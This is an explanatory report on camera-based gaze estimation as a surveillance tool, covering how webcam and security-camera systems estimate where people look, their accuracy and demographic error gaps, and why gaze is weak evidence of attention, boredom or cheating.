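# Camera-Based Gaze Estimation as Surveillance: Attention Monitoring, Privacy and the Law

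## What is camera-based gaze estimation?

Camera-based gaze estimation uses software to analyze ordinary video or photographs and work out where a person is looking. The images can come from a laptop webcam, a phone, a classroom camera or a security camera. For each frame, the software usually estimates the person's gaze as a line in space or a spot on a screen. Scientists have recorded eye movements for well over a century, mostly with special instruments and volunteers. Software can now do this less precisely with cameras that most offices, schools and homes already have. Employers, schools, exam companies and advertisers use the results to judge whether people are paying attention.

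### Directions, points and jumps

The basic quantity is the gaze direction, a three-dimensional line from the eye towards whatever the person looks at. Engineers usually write it as two angles, one horizontal and one vertical. The gaze point is where that line lands on a screen, a shelf or a wall. To calculate the point from the direction, the software also needs the position of the screen relative to the camera. Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision tools, warns developers in its guide that an angle of 15 degrees to the right does not identify the button or object a person is looking at. When one camera captures both the person and her surroundings, software can instead try to identify the object or person she is looking at, which researchers call gaze-target estimation or gaze following.

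An error in the estimated gaze angle matters more the farther away a person is looking. One degree covers about a centimetre on a laptop 60 centimetres from the eyes and almost nine centimetres on a wall five metres away. An error of five degrees is therefore a nuisance at a desk, but across a room it is more than 40 centimetres, enough to misidentify whom someone is looking at.

People see sharply only with the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, so they point it at one thing after another. A fixation is a pause on one spot, and in reading it lasts roughly a fifth to a third of a second. A saccade is the fast jump to the next spot. Saccades last 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to Ghosh, Dhall and colleagues' survey *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021). The eyes make three to five of them a second, according to Nyström, Hooge and colleagues' *The fundamentals of eye tracking part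 3* (2025), a guide for researchers choosing equipment. A webcam that takes 30 pictures a second captures one every 33 milliseconds, which is fast enough to catch most fixations but too slow to follow the course of a saccade.

Specialists do not fully agree on what "fixation" and "saccade" mean. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and collected a wide variety of definitions, with no clear link to the researchers' background or experience. Part of the disagreement comes from the frame of reference. If someone keeps looking at a cup while turning her head, her eyes rotate in their sockets but her gaze stays on the same spot in the room, so a headset records movement while a camera on the desk should record none.

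The example also shows why the head matters. Gaze direction combines where the head points with where the eyes point within it, and some people turn their heads more while others move their eyes more. When the eyes are only a few pixels wide in the image, software has to rely mostly on the head, so its output is closer to an estimate of head direction than of gaze.

### Infrared trackers and ordinary cameras

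The standard research instrument for measuring gaze is the infrared eye tracker, which shines infrared light at the eye and films the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. As the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the reflection, and the offset between them indicates the gaze direction. An ordinary camera has no infrared lamp, so it can't use this method. Most current camera systems instead use a machine learning model that has learned from many pictures how faces and eyes look when people gaze in various directions. Researchers call this the appearance-based approach.

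Webcams have other handicaps besides the missing lamp. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), whose company Chiasm makes a webcam tracker, point out in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* that webcam images are often only 640 by 480 pixels, with the eye filling a small part of them. Webcams also adjust exposure and compress the picture in ways the researchers don't control, and the participant may slouch, move or sit in the dark.

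| | Infrared eye tracker | Ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Infrared lamp and dedicated camera, sometimes with a chin rest or headset | Webcam, phone or security camera |
| Images per second | Up to 2,000 in laboratories | Typically 30 to 60 |
| Distance | About 50 to 90 cm for most commercial desktop devices | Any distance at which the software can find the face or head, with larger errors as the image of it shrinks |
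| People at once | Usually one | Everyone the software can pick out in the picture |
| Calibration | Normally part of the set-up | Helps a great deal, but many systems skip it |
| Cooperation | The person sits in range and follows instructions | None for a rough estimate |

Zhang, Sugano and Bulling (2019), in *Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications*, compared a webcam with an entry-level infrared device. They recorded 20 people looking at dots on a large display from six distances between 30 and 180 centimetres. The infrared device was about two degrees more accurate within its working range, while the webcam method's accuracy barely changed with distance. However, each volunteer had first looked at 60 calibration dots, and security cameras get no such calibration. Without it, the webcam error more than doubled.

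Calibration means adjusting a system to one person by having them look at known points, usually between one and 13. It is needed because the fovea lies several degrees to one side of the axis that runs through the pupil and the centre of the eyeball, and this offset differs between people by up to three degrees, according to Ghosh and colleagues. No visible feature of the eye shows the offset, so Nyström and colleagues conclude that accurate gaze estimation is probably impossible without the person's cooperation.

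This offers less protection than it seems to, for two reasons. First, much monitoring only needs to detect something coarse, such as whether someone faces the screen, so a few degrees of error hardly matter. Second, people can cooperate without meaning to. WebGazer, the most widely used webcam tracker in research, can learn from mouse clicks, on the assumption that people look where they click. Software on a work computer could in principle collect such calibration data from an employee all day without her knowledge.

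### From contact lenses to everyday photographs

Histories of the field usually begin in 1879 with the French ophthalmologist Louis Émile Javal, who reported that readers' eyes cross a line of text in jumps. *Ewald Hering's (1879) "On Muscle Sounds of the Eye"*, a translation with commentary, credits the measurements to Lamare, who worked in Javal's laboratory and listened to the movements through a tube attached to a small drum. Around 1900 Edmund Huey used a more unpleasant method, fixing an aluminium pointer to a kind of contact lens. In 1901 Raymond Dodge and T. S. Cline recorded eye movements without touching the eye by photographing light reflected from the cornea, though Özalp, Halaç and colleagues (2026) note in *Eye-Tracking Research* that their device recorded only horizontal movement and required a still head. By 1935 Guy Thomas Buswell had filmed the eyes of 200 people looking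 at pictures. He assumed that the centre of fixation was also the centre of attention, although *Looking at Buswell's pictures* recounts that George Stratton had warned against confusing the two in 1902. Researchers began using television cameras in the 1970s, and infrared light became standard during the 1980s. The Swedish company Tobii released a remote tracker in 2001.

Gaze estimation without an infrared lamp took longer to develop. *When I Look into Your Eyes* (Cazzato, Leo and colleagues, 2020) describes the change as a shift of complexity from hardware to software, made possible by cheap cameras and better machine learning. Shumeet Baluja and Dean Pomerleau had tried a neural network on the problem as early as 1994, but deep learning, which trains large networks on many examples, became common in the field only around 2015, with work such as *Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation in the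 Wild* (2015) and *Eye Tracking for Everyone* (2016). Progress was then limited by a shortage of examples with a known gaze direction, because someone had to sit and look at targets to produce them. MPIIGaze, a widely used collection, covers 15 people, and the later Gaze360 covers 238. *FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) avoided this limit by using software to label photographs. For each head, one model estimated the spot the person was looking at and another estimated the depth of the scene, and the line from the head to the spot became the label. This produced about 3.24 million labelled heads from 17 public image collections, including Flickr photographs and pictures of celebrities. The labels are crude, about 16 degrees off on average when checked against measured gaze, so the researchers then refined the model on accurate data. The photographs add variety, including the odd angles, bad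 light and hidden faces that surveillance cameras also have to deal with.

### Why the camera-only version matters for surveillance

To track the gaze of 200 office workers with infrared devices, an employer would have to buy 200 devices and persuade each worker to sit in front of one properly. Camera-only software can use the webcams already in the workers' laptops, so adding another person costs almost nothing.

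One camera can also cover a group. Until a few years ago, software typically found each face, cropped it and analysed it separately, so the work grew with the size of the crowd. Zhang, Liu and Lu, who name surveillance systems among the uses of gaze estimation, found in *GazeOnce* (2022) that such methods usually fell behind live video once a picture held more than five faces. Their model processes the whole picture in a single pass of about 25 milliseconds, even with more than ten faces. However, its error on the smallest faces was about three times its error on the largest, so its estimates for distant people, such as those in the back row of a lecture hall, would be far less reliable than for those at the front.

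Gaze estimation works on stored recordings as well as live video. The free toolkit that Zhang, Sugano and Bulling released accepts saved video and single photographs, and Roboflow's guide shows developers how to process a recorded file, giving each face a number that stays with it from frame to frame. Researchers can also code gaze by hand from webcam videos, and *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* includes advice on doing so. A company that archived its video meetings last year for some harmless reason could therefore extract gaze data from them today, after the chance to ask the participants' permission has passed.

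Camera-based gaze estimation is also easier to hide than infrared tracking. Infrared trackers are usually noticeable because they involve a device under the screen or a row of dots to look at. A camera-only system that skips calibration adds nothing visible to a camera that people have stopped noticing. The subject doesn't even have to face the camera. Li and Soleymani designed FlexGaze to work from a crop of the head, including one taken from behind, where the eyes are hidden and the estimate has to rely on the head and whatever else the crop contains. They have published the models and the code, so anyone with modest programming skill can use them.

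### One clip, five claims

Suppose an employee is taking a compulsory online course at her desk with her webcam on. The course ends with a test, and she is not allowed to use notes. In one 20-second clip from the test, her head and eyes turn down and to the left for six seconds and then return to the screen. From this clip, a monitoring system could report that she looked away from the screen, that she was not paying attention, that she was bored, that she was tired, or that she was cheating.

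The claim that she looked away is about geometry, and a person watching the clip could check it. But it also depends on facts the clip may not show. If the test has a second window open on a monitor to her left, looking there isn't looking away. Someone also has to decide how far and for how long her eyes must stray before it counts.

Attention is the selection of some information for processing over the rest. It often goes where the eyes go, but people can attend to things they are not looking at (covert attention), and they can stare at a screen while thinking about something else. Our employee may have looked down to concentrate on a hard question. To say that she was not attending, an observer would need to know what the task demanded during those six seconds and whether she took it in, for instance from her answer. Engagement is broader than attention. It is a person's sustained involvement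 in an activity, with effort and some interest, over a session or a whole course, so those six seconds are almost no evidence of whether she was engaged.

Boredom is an emotion, a usually short-lived feeling about something, such as a task that fails to hold a person's interest. Someone who glances away from her work may be bored, but she may just as well be worried about a noise or amused by a message. Evidence of boredom would have to come from her own account and the context, and European law has special rules for inferring emotions. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform after long effort, long hours or too little sleep, and it can occur in someone who finds the work fascinating. Evidence of it builds up over time, in slow eyelid closures, slowing responses and the number of hours since she last slept, so one turn of the head cannot establish it.

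Vendors and researchers often treat the first of these statements as if it implied the others. Roboflow defines gaze detection as finding the direction or target of a person's "visual attention", which assumes that people attend to what they look at. Zhang, Sugano and Bulling list studies that use eye-tracking data to recognise interest, engagement, emotional states and signs of disease. Such studies look for statistical patterns, often across many eye movements and many people, and those patterns are weak evidence for judging one woman from one clip.

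Concluding that she cheated requires the most information. An observer would need to know what lay to her left, whether the rules prohibited it, and whether she used it intentionally. Looking at a page of notes and looking at a crying child can produce exactly the same gaze angles. Software that flagged every six-second look down could therefore flag mostly innocent people, even if it measured every glance perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees take the test and 20 cheat, all by looking down at notes for six seconds. If 300 of the 980 honest employees also look down for that long at some point, the software would flag 320 people, 300 of them innocent.

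## How does a camera system work out where someone is looking, and how accurate is it?

The test-taking example assumed software that measures every glance perfectly. Real software estimates where someone is looking in a series of steps, each based on the one before, so an early error carries through to the final result. The size of the final error depends on the person, the camera and the room, and above all on how closely the software's training images resemble the ones it has to interpret.

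### From a picture to two angles

A detector first draws a box around each face in the picture, and a second model marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The software then crops the picture to the face. There is no standard way to crop, but the review *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (2021) gives one common method, a square centred on the landmarks and 1.5 times as wide as the greatest distance between them. A gaze model works best on faces framed like those in its training pictures. When Li and Soleymani shifted and resized the crops, the errors of two other models generally varied more than those of their own model, FlexGaze. A developer who pairs a gaze model with an unsuitable face detector may therefore never reach the published accuracy.

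The software next estimates the head pose, meaning which way the head points and where it is relative to the camera. It looks for the position and rotation at which the landmarks on a generic three-dimensional face model would line up with those in the picture. Distance is the hard part, since a small face nearby and a large face farther away can look the same to a single camera. *WEBEYETRACK* (Davalos, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker for web browsers that solves this with the iris, whose diameter varies little between people. The tracker assumes an iris 1.2 centimetres wide and compares it with the width of the face to work out the face's real size. It then starts from a distance of 60 centimetres and adjusts it until the model face fits the picture.

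The same pair of eyes looks different when the head tilts or moves to the edge of the frame. To spare the neural network from having to learn all these variations, the software redraws the face as an imaginary camera would have seen it from a fixed distance, pointing straight at the face and rolled so that the head is upright. Engineers call this normalisation. In the version that *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016) describes, a matrix R rotates the camera and a matrix S changes the distance:

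M = S R, with S = diag(1, 1, dₙ/d)

W = Cₙ M Cᵣ⁻¹

Here d is the real distance to the face, dₙ is the chosen standard distance, and Cᵣ and Cₙ describe the optics of the real and the imaginary camera. W is the transformation that warps the picture. The 2016 method also applied M to the gaze direction. Later work applied only the rotation R, because changing the distance does not change where a person is looking.

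Full normalisation needs the head pose and the distance, which have to be estimated from an ordinary camera's images. *MAGE* (2025) therefore proposes a simpler version that uses only the box around the face. It turns the imaginary camera towards the middle of the box but does not straighten a tilted head. FlexGaze does much the same with a box around the whole head. Li and Soleymani tilted FlexGaze's training pictures at random by up to 15 degrees to give the network practice with heads that are not upright.

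The neural network takes the normalised picture, often only 224 by 224 pixels, and typically outputs two angles, yaw (horizontal) and pitch (vertical). During training, a program compares the network's angles with the true ones for many thousands of pictures and repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The network learns whatever visible patterns go with gaze direction in its training pictures, which may include the eyelids, the angle of the head and the lighting, without being told to measure the pupil. Some networks also output a measure of uncertainty. FlexGaze, for instance, gives a number for how tightly the probable directions cluster around its estimate. A monitoring product could use such a number to discard doubtful estimates, but the people it monitors would have no way of knowing whether it did.

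### From two angles to a spot on the screen

To find the gaze point, the software first turns the two angles into an arrow in space. Let x run to the right of the picture, y downwards and z from the camera into the room. With yaw θ and pitch φ both at zero when the person looks straight towards the camera, the gaze vector is:

g = (−cos φ sin θ, −sin φ, −cos φ cos θ)

*Recurrent CNN for 3D Gaze Estimation using Appearance and Shape Cues* (2018) gives the reverse calculation, θ = arctan(gₓ/g_z) and φ = arcsin(−g_y).

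Suppose our employee's eyes are 60 centimetres straight in front of her webcam, and the network outputs a yaw of 10 degrees and a pitch of −5 degrees. Her gaze vector is then about (−0.173, 0.087, −0.981). The last number is negative because she is looking back towards the camera.

The gaze point is where this arrow meets the screen. Let o be the position of her eyes, T any known point on the screen, and n an arrow at right angles to the screen. The software calculates how far along the gaze line the screen lies, and then the point itself:

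k = n · (T − o) / (n · g)

t = o + k g

If the webcam lies in the plane of the screen, T can be (0, 0, 0) and n is (0, 0, 1). Her eyes are at (0, 0, 60), so k is about 61.2 and t is about (−10.6, 5.3, 0). She is looking at a spot 5.3 centimetres below the webcam and 10.6 centimetres to her right. One more shift and rotation converts this into screen coordinates, which the software can use to find the pixel.

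The calculated gaze point also depends on the distance to the face and the position of the screen or other surface. If the software estimates that her face is 50 centimetres away instead of 60, the horizontal distance shrinks from 10.6 centimetres to 8.8, even though both angles are correct. A laptop's webcam has a fixed place above the display, but the software can't detect where an employee has put her second monitor. In a classroom or shop, someone has to measure the camera's position relative to the walls, shelves or boards. The tracker that Davalos and colleagues built avoids calculating the gaze point from angles and distances because its network outputs the point directly, as a fraction of the screen's width and height.

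The last step, which some systems skip, is calibration. The simplest method shows the person a few dots, measures the average error and subtracts it from later estimates. Davalos and colleagues instead use nine dots to adjust the last part of the network. During training, a program repeatedly adapted the network to nine pictures of one person, tested it on 100 other pictures of the same person, and changed the starting values so that the next adaptation would work better. The whole model is small enough to run on the user's own device, and some developers present on-device processing as a privacy measure.

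### What a few degrees of error mean

Researchers measure accuracy by the angular error, the angle between the estimated gaze vector ĝ and the true one g:

error = arccos( g · ĝ / (|g| |ĝ|) )

If the employee's true yaw is 10 degrees and the software estimates 14, with the pitch correct, the angular error is just under four degrees. An error of ε degrees moves the estimated gaze point by roughly D tan ε, where D is the distance from the eyes to the target. The table shows how this error limits the claims a monitoring system might make.

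| Error and distance | Size of the miss | Claims that survive | Claims that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° at 60 cm | 4 cm | She looked at the screen, or well away from it. She looked at the upper left part of it. | She read this line. She looked at this small button. |
| 10° at 60 cm | 11 cm | She faced the laptop, or turned away from it. | She looked at the left half of the screen. She looked at notes just beside it. |
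| 4° at 5 m | 35 cm | He looked at the board and not out of the window. | He looked at this one of two people sitting side by side. |
| 10° at 5 m | 88 cm | He looked towards the front of the room. | He looked at the teacher and not at the screen next to her. |

The distance in the formula is from the eyes to the target, so a distant camera does not by itself increase the error in the gaze point. If a student in the back row looks at a phone 40 centimetres from her face, an error of 10 degrees moves the gaze point by only about seven centimetres. A camera at the front of the room could in principle tell whether she is looking at her desk or the board. It is much harder to tell whether she is looking at the phone or the notebook next to it, particularly because the angular error tends to grow when her face covers only a few pixels.

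These figures are also averages, and single frames can be much worse. If the errors scatter around the true direction in a bell curve with an average of four degrees, about one frame in 23 will be off by more than eight. A sensible rule for detecting when someone looks away from the screen would therefore allow a wide margin around its edge. But at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a 10-degree margin is more than 10 centimetres wide, so the system could miss a glance at a phone beside the screen. A narrower margin would catch more of these glances but would also wrongly flag more people who are looking at the screen.

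### How accurate are current systems?

A gaze model's error is hard to interpret without knowing which images the researchers tested it on. Some tests take the training and test images from the same collection, usually with different people in each part. The cameras, rooms and tasks stay the same, so the score predicts accuracy well only in offices that resemble the researchers' set-up. Other tests use a collection the model was not trained on, so the cameras, rooms and tasks all change at once, as they do when a company installs the software somewhere new.

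By 2021, gaze estimation had already improved substantially on familiar data. In the benchmark in *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning*, a 2015 network design had an average error of 6.4 degrees on MPIIFaceGaze, a collection of laptop webcam pictures from daily life, and the best later method reached 3.7 degrees. The lowest error on Gaze360, which shows people indoors and outdoors in a wide range of head positions, was 11 degrees.

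Qu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGAZE*, reported errors of 3.0 degrees on the laptop pictures and 9.1 on Gaze360, again on familiar data. They first trained a "teacher" network on pictures with measured gaze and used it to label 1.4 million faces without measurements. A second network filtered out unreliable labels, and a "student" network learned from the measured labels and the generated labels that remained. The method also reduced errors on collections not used in training. On the laboratory collection RT-GENE, the error was almost 21 degrees without the extra faces and nine with the full method.

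Each row of the next table shows one method's results on one collection, first after training that included pictures from that collection and then after training that did not. The rows come from different experimental set-ups, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the model in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* to monitor drivers, but also tested it on general collections.

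| Test pictures | Researchers | Familiar | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop webcams (MPIIFaceGaze) | Qu and colleagues | 3.0° | 3.4° |
| Laptop webcams (MPIIFaceGaze) | Cao and colleagues | 4.1° | 6.9° |
| Laboratory portraits (Columbia) | Li and Soleymani | 4.4° | 4.5° |
| Laboratory, free head movement (RT-GENE) | Qu and colleagues | 5.4° | 9.1° |
| Laboratory, free head movement (RT-GENE) | Li and Soleymani | 6.2° | 10.2° |
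| Inside cars (IVGaze) | Qu and colleagues | 6.7° | 10.8° |
| Indoor scenes, visible faces (GFIE) | Li and Soleymani | 11.1° | 14.3° |

The best models now lose little accuracy when they move from one set of frontal, well-framed faces to another. They lose more in cars and rooms, where people turn their heads and the camera sits at an odd angle. Outsiders can't easily check the best reported accuracy figures. Li and Soleymani left OmniGaze out of their comparison because they could not obtain the trained model and found the description of its test data insufficient.

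Li and Soleymani tested UniGaze, a general-purpose model that learned what faces look like from a large picture collection before it learned to estimate gaze. Its largest version had errors of 3.5 to 5.4 degrees on four of the five collections in its training data, but 16 degrees on the fifth, Gaze360. On collections it had not been trained on, its error was 4.5 degrees for the Columbia portraits but 26.9 degrees for RT-GENE, barely better than the 27.2 degrees from giving the same average direction for every picture. A much smaller version of UniGaze had an error of 11 degrees on RT-GENE, so a bigger model is not necessarily a safer choice. Li and Soleymani made a competing model, but they published their evaluation tools, so others can repeat the test.

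Comparing a model with such a constant guess helps show how much it has learned. On Gaze360 the guess is wrong by 51 degrees, so an error of 11 degrees shows real skill. On GazeCapture, a collection of 1,474 people using phones and tablets, the guess is wrong by only 7.8 degrees, probably because people hold these devices in front of their faces and their gaze hardly moves. When Li and Soleymani trained FlexGaze only on its crude automatic labels, both versions did worse than the constant guess on GazeCapture. The larger version was wrong by 12.3 degrees and the smaller by 10.6, though both beat the guess on the other seven collections.

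Fine-tuning, which means further training on accurately measured data, fixed this on some collections but made the error worse on others. Li and Soleymani fine-tuned the model on four of five collections and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each collection had been used as the test. The larger model's error fell from 12.3 to 5.1 degrees on GazeCapture and from 11.7 to 5.1 on the laptop pictures. It rose from 12.5 to 17.7 on Gaze360 and from 13.5 to 17.0 on ETH-XGaze, a laboratory collection with extreme head turns. The increase on ETH-XGaze came from people looking more than 30 degrees away from the camera, for whom the error rose by 6.5 degrees, while for everyone else it fell by 5.3.

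This matters for surveillance because a webcam above a screen mostly sees people who look near it, while a camera in the corner of a classroom mostly sees people who look elsewhere. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error of five degrees based on screen-based tests, then sell a product that is off by 17 degrees when mounted on a ceiling. When the software can't detect a face at all, FlexGaze's average error after fine-tuning on all eight collections is 16 degrees on GFIE and 20 on Gaze360. At a distance of five metres, an error of 20 degrees puts the estimated gaze point about 1.8 metres from the true one.

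Errors also grow while a person works. The 2.32-centimetre error that Davalos and colleagues advertise is for phones and tablets, tested on pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. The equivalent error for laptops was 4.56 centimetres. They then tested the laptop-trained model on an unseen collection in which people read and typed for about 20 minutes, far less time than many exams last. The model was calibrated on nine dots at the start of each session. Its error was 7.24 centimetres in the opening dot test, which had also supplied the calibration pictures, and 8.72 at the end. These two figures add the horizontal miss to the vertical one, so the straight-line miss at the end was somewhere between six and nine centimetres, a fifth or more of the width of a typical laptop screen. WebGazer did worse, with its error rising from 7.79 to 11.62 centimetres.

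Using several frames can reduce the error. Samaniego Alonso, Lazkano Ortega and Rodriguez Rodriguez (2025), in *CapStARE*, found that their model's error on ETH-XGaze fell from 5.9 degrees with a single picture to 3.4 with nine neighbouring ones. Because the model estimates gaze for the middle picture, a live system would have to wait for the next four, which takes about an eighth of a second at 30 frames per second. They report an error of 2.65 degrees on the laptop pictures without any training on them, which is better than Qu and colleagues achieved with such training. They attribute the low figure partly to the narrow range of gaze angles in that collection and warn that their comparisons with other models are not strictly controlled. The position of the fovea, which no picture shows, can also differ between people by more than 2.65 degrees, so the result needs repeating before anyone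 relies on it.

### Following a gaze across a room

At four metres, a 15-degree error in gaze direction puts the estimated target more than a metre off. People still have little trouble seeing whom a friend is looking at across a room, because they combine the direction of her face with what they can see in that direction. Gaze-target estimation works similarly, using a camera that captures both the person and her surroundings.

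Miao, Golani and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-view Gaze Target Estimation*, explain how this works with one camera and with two. With one, a network estimates the gaze vector g from a crop of the head. Another model estimates how far away each point in the picture is, which lets the software place every pixel in three dimensions. For each pixel, the software takes the line V from the person's eyes to that pixel and scores how well it agrees with the gaze vector:

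score = max(0, V · g / (|V| |g|))

The score is 1 along the gaze line and fades quickly beyond about 26 degrees to the side, where it falls below 0.9. The result resembles a torch beam coming from the person's head. Another network combines this beam with the contents of the picture to map likely targets and estimate the probability that the target is in the picture.

A single camera struggles when the person turns her back to it or looks at something outside the frame. Miao and colleagues therefore added a second view. Their software estimates the gaze vector from each camera, keeps the less uncertain estimate and rotates it to match the other camera's view. To test this, they photographed 28 people with six synchronised cameras in a common room, a small shop, a kitchen and a laboratory. Each person pointed a laser at a spot, then switched it off and kept looking there, so the researchers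 knew the true target without leaving a visible mark on it.

The researchers tested the model on each of the four rooms in turn, after training it on the other three. They measured errors as a fraction of the picture's size. When the second camera could see both the person's head and the target, the average error fell from 0.151 with one view to 0.129 with two. The best existing single-camera method reached 0.141, and always choosing the middle of the picture gave 0.259. In a picture that spans six metres of a room, 0.129 is roughly 75 centimetres, so even the two-camera system often can't tell which of several neighbouring objects a person is looking at. The second camera reduced the error by about 23 per cent if it saw the face from the front or side, but only by nine per cent if it saw the back of the head. If it did not see the head at all, the system did about as well as the best single-camera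 methods.

The model can also work when one camera sees only the person and the other sees only the thing she is looking at. Its error was 0.188 in this case, against 0.245 for always choosing the middle. Miao and colleagues needed exact camera positions and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the room, which they made in advance from six pictures. A shop or lecture hall with fixed cameras would have to do this only once per room. After that, turning away from one camera would protect people less than they might expect.

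These systems gain accuracy by relying on what people usually look at. Cao and colleagues do this explicitly, with one camera on the driver's face and another on the road. Their system divides the road image into objects and gives each type a weight, from 1.5 for a person and 1.4 for a car down to 0.5 for the sky. The weights count more when the measured gaze is more ambiguous, so a driver who stares at the sky just above a pedestrian may be recorded as watching the pedestrian. This approach is reasonable for drivers in general, but it makes the record weak evidence for or against a particular driver.

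In Cao and colleagues' simulator, participants looked at highlighted objects on a screen about a metre away, immediately after a 25-dot calibration, and the system identified the right object 96 per cent of the time. On recordings from real roads, it was right 80 per cent of the time for cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights, and 86 per cent for the road itself. The researchers calibrated the system separately for each recording, using 30 per cent of its frames, spread evenly throughout, and left out the moments when drivers looked at things like buildings or the sky. The system would probably be less accurate in a car with a new driver, without that calibration and with those moments included.

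### Who gets worse results?

An average error can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) checked five published models for such differences, training them on Gaze360 and testing them on Gaze360 and GazeCapture. Neither dataset records ethnicity or gender, so software assigned each person to one of three ethnic groups and one of two genders, and a human annotator corrected obvious mistakes. Black people appear in only about seven per cent of the pictures in each dataset, while men and women appear about equally often.

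On the Gaze360 dataset, all five models had errors of about 10 to 12 degrees, and the errors were 0.8 to 1.5 degrees larger for Black people than for white people. Errors were also 0.3 to 1.2 degrees larger for Asian people than for white people, and 0.2 to 0.8 degrees larger for men than for women. On GazeCapture, which the models had not been trained on, the gap between Black and white people was wider for three models, reaching 4.4 degrees for CrossGaze (21.2 for Black people and 16.8 for white people). One model had smaller errors for Black people, but its errors were about 40 degrees for every group, so the difference hardly matters. Gender differences on GazeCapture were small and inconsistent in the other four models.

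The study's statistical tests probably overstate how certain these gaps are, because they treat each frame as an independent observation even though many frames show the same person in the same light. The consistency across models is more persuasive than any single test, but all five models were trained on Gaze360, so the results may reflect that dataset more than gaze estimation in general.

Akgül and colleagues tried three common ways of making the smaller groups count for more: oversampling, which duplicates their pictures; resampling, which draws their pictures more often; and loss reweighting, which penalises errors on them more heavily. None worked reliably. Resampling reduced the gap between Black and white people in a model called PureGaze from 1.5 to 0.7 degrees on Gaze360, though partly by making the estimates for white people worse. Oversampling almost doubled CrossGaze's gap,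 from 0.8 to 1.5. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that extra copies of a picture don't help if the eyes in it are hard to make out, and that ethnicity may coincide with lighting or location in the training data.

A gap of 1.5 degrees in average error can matter a great deal once software applies a threshold. One of the five models had an average error of 10.2 degrees for white people and 11.7 for Black people. If a white person and a Black person with those average errors both look exactly where they should, and the errors follow a bell curve, a rule that flags any estimate more than 20 degrees off would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of the white person's frames and 10 per cent of the Black person's. A similar mechanism may contribute to bias in exam software.

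There is much less evidence on glasses, eye conditions and lighting. Akgül and colleagues studied only ethnicity and gender, and the averages in the accuracy tests above do not separate people with glasses from people without, or well-lit faces from poorly lit ones. The in-car result in the table, 10.8 degrees on unseen data, comes from a setting with difficult light, but cars also differ from desks in camera position and head movement, so the result does not show how much of the error is due to the light. GazeOnce made larger errors on small faces, which suggests that distance matters too.

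The way the software works suggests who is likely to have trouble with it. Reflections on glasses can hide the eyes, and strong lenses for short-sightedness make the iris look smaller. A method that assumes a 1.2-centimetre iris would then overestimate the size of the face and place it too far away. Davalos and colleagues' tracker suppresses its estimates when the eyelids seem closed, as in a blink, so it might often lose track of someone with drooping eyelids. Full-face models give one direction for both eyes, which makes little sense for a person with a squint, whose eyes point in different directions. Calibration could correct a squint that stays constant, since the software would learn which eye position goes with which dot. It would do little for someone with nystagmus, whose eyes move involuntarily, because the offset keeps changing. The software could record such a person as constantly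 glancing around while she reads one sentence.

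## Does where people look show what they are attending to?

Better cameras and models could reduce these errors, but the software would still measure gaze, while employers and schools want to know about attention. Where people look is good evidence of what they are attending to if the task depends on seeing and someone can match the gaze to what was on the page or screen. It is much weaker evidence of whether they are thinking about the task, which is what most attention monitoring tries to judge.

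### Why gaze is evidence of attention

When people move their eyes, their attention usually moves to the same place first. In *Saccade Target Selection and Object Recognition*, Deubel and Schneider (1996) told people to prepare an eye movement to one position in a row of characters, then briefly showed a character to identify before their eyes had moved. People identified the character much better when it appeared at the position they were about to look at than when it appeared at a neighboring position. A fixation is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the person has attended to that place, at least for a moment.

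In reading, the link extends to how long the eyes stay on a word. The psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980 that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it (the immediacy assumption) and keep their eyes on it for as long as they are processing it (the eye-mind assumption). If both hold, the time spent on a word measures the mental work it takes. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, drew on recordings of 14 students reading 15 passages. The students paused longer where the text needed more processing. Critics objected that this mixed up how hard a word is with how it looks, since a long word may need several fixations just because of its length. They found that most of the variation in viewing time did come from the number of fixations, not from how long each one lasted. A more modest version of the idea has survived. *The fundamentals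 of eye tracking part 2*, a 2025 guide for researchers, describes theories that assume a fairly tight link between eye and mind in normal reading.

Even webcam recordings can show the link between gaze and attention if the task ties gaze closely to content. In the New Hampshire dataset, 278 people read or listened to three-sentence stories at home, with three possible endings on the screen throughout. The researchers used webcam gaze to predict whether each person would choose the right ending, and reached a kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their best model used only how long people looked at the endings and at the middle of the screen. Gaze was a weaker predictor of whether people's minds had wandered from the story, with a kappa of 0.15.

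### When eyes and mind part company

People can move their attention without moving their eyes. *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) describes an experiment in which people looked at the centre of a screen and pressed a key as soon as a small square appeared seven degrees to the left or right. A second before the square appeared, a cue indicated which side to expect, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. Compared with trials that had a neutral cue, people responded faster when the square appeared on the expected side and slower when it appeared on the other. Their eyes moved by more than one degree on fewer than four per cent of trials, and those trials did not change the result. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times, according to the companion site to Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception, 4e*.

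Seven degrees is about seven centimetres on a laptop screen, so an employee can watch for a message in the corner while looking at a document. But people who are free to move their eyes usually soon look at what they are attending to, so covert attention probably explains only a small share of a monitoring system's mistakes.

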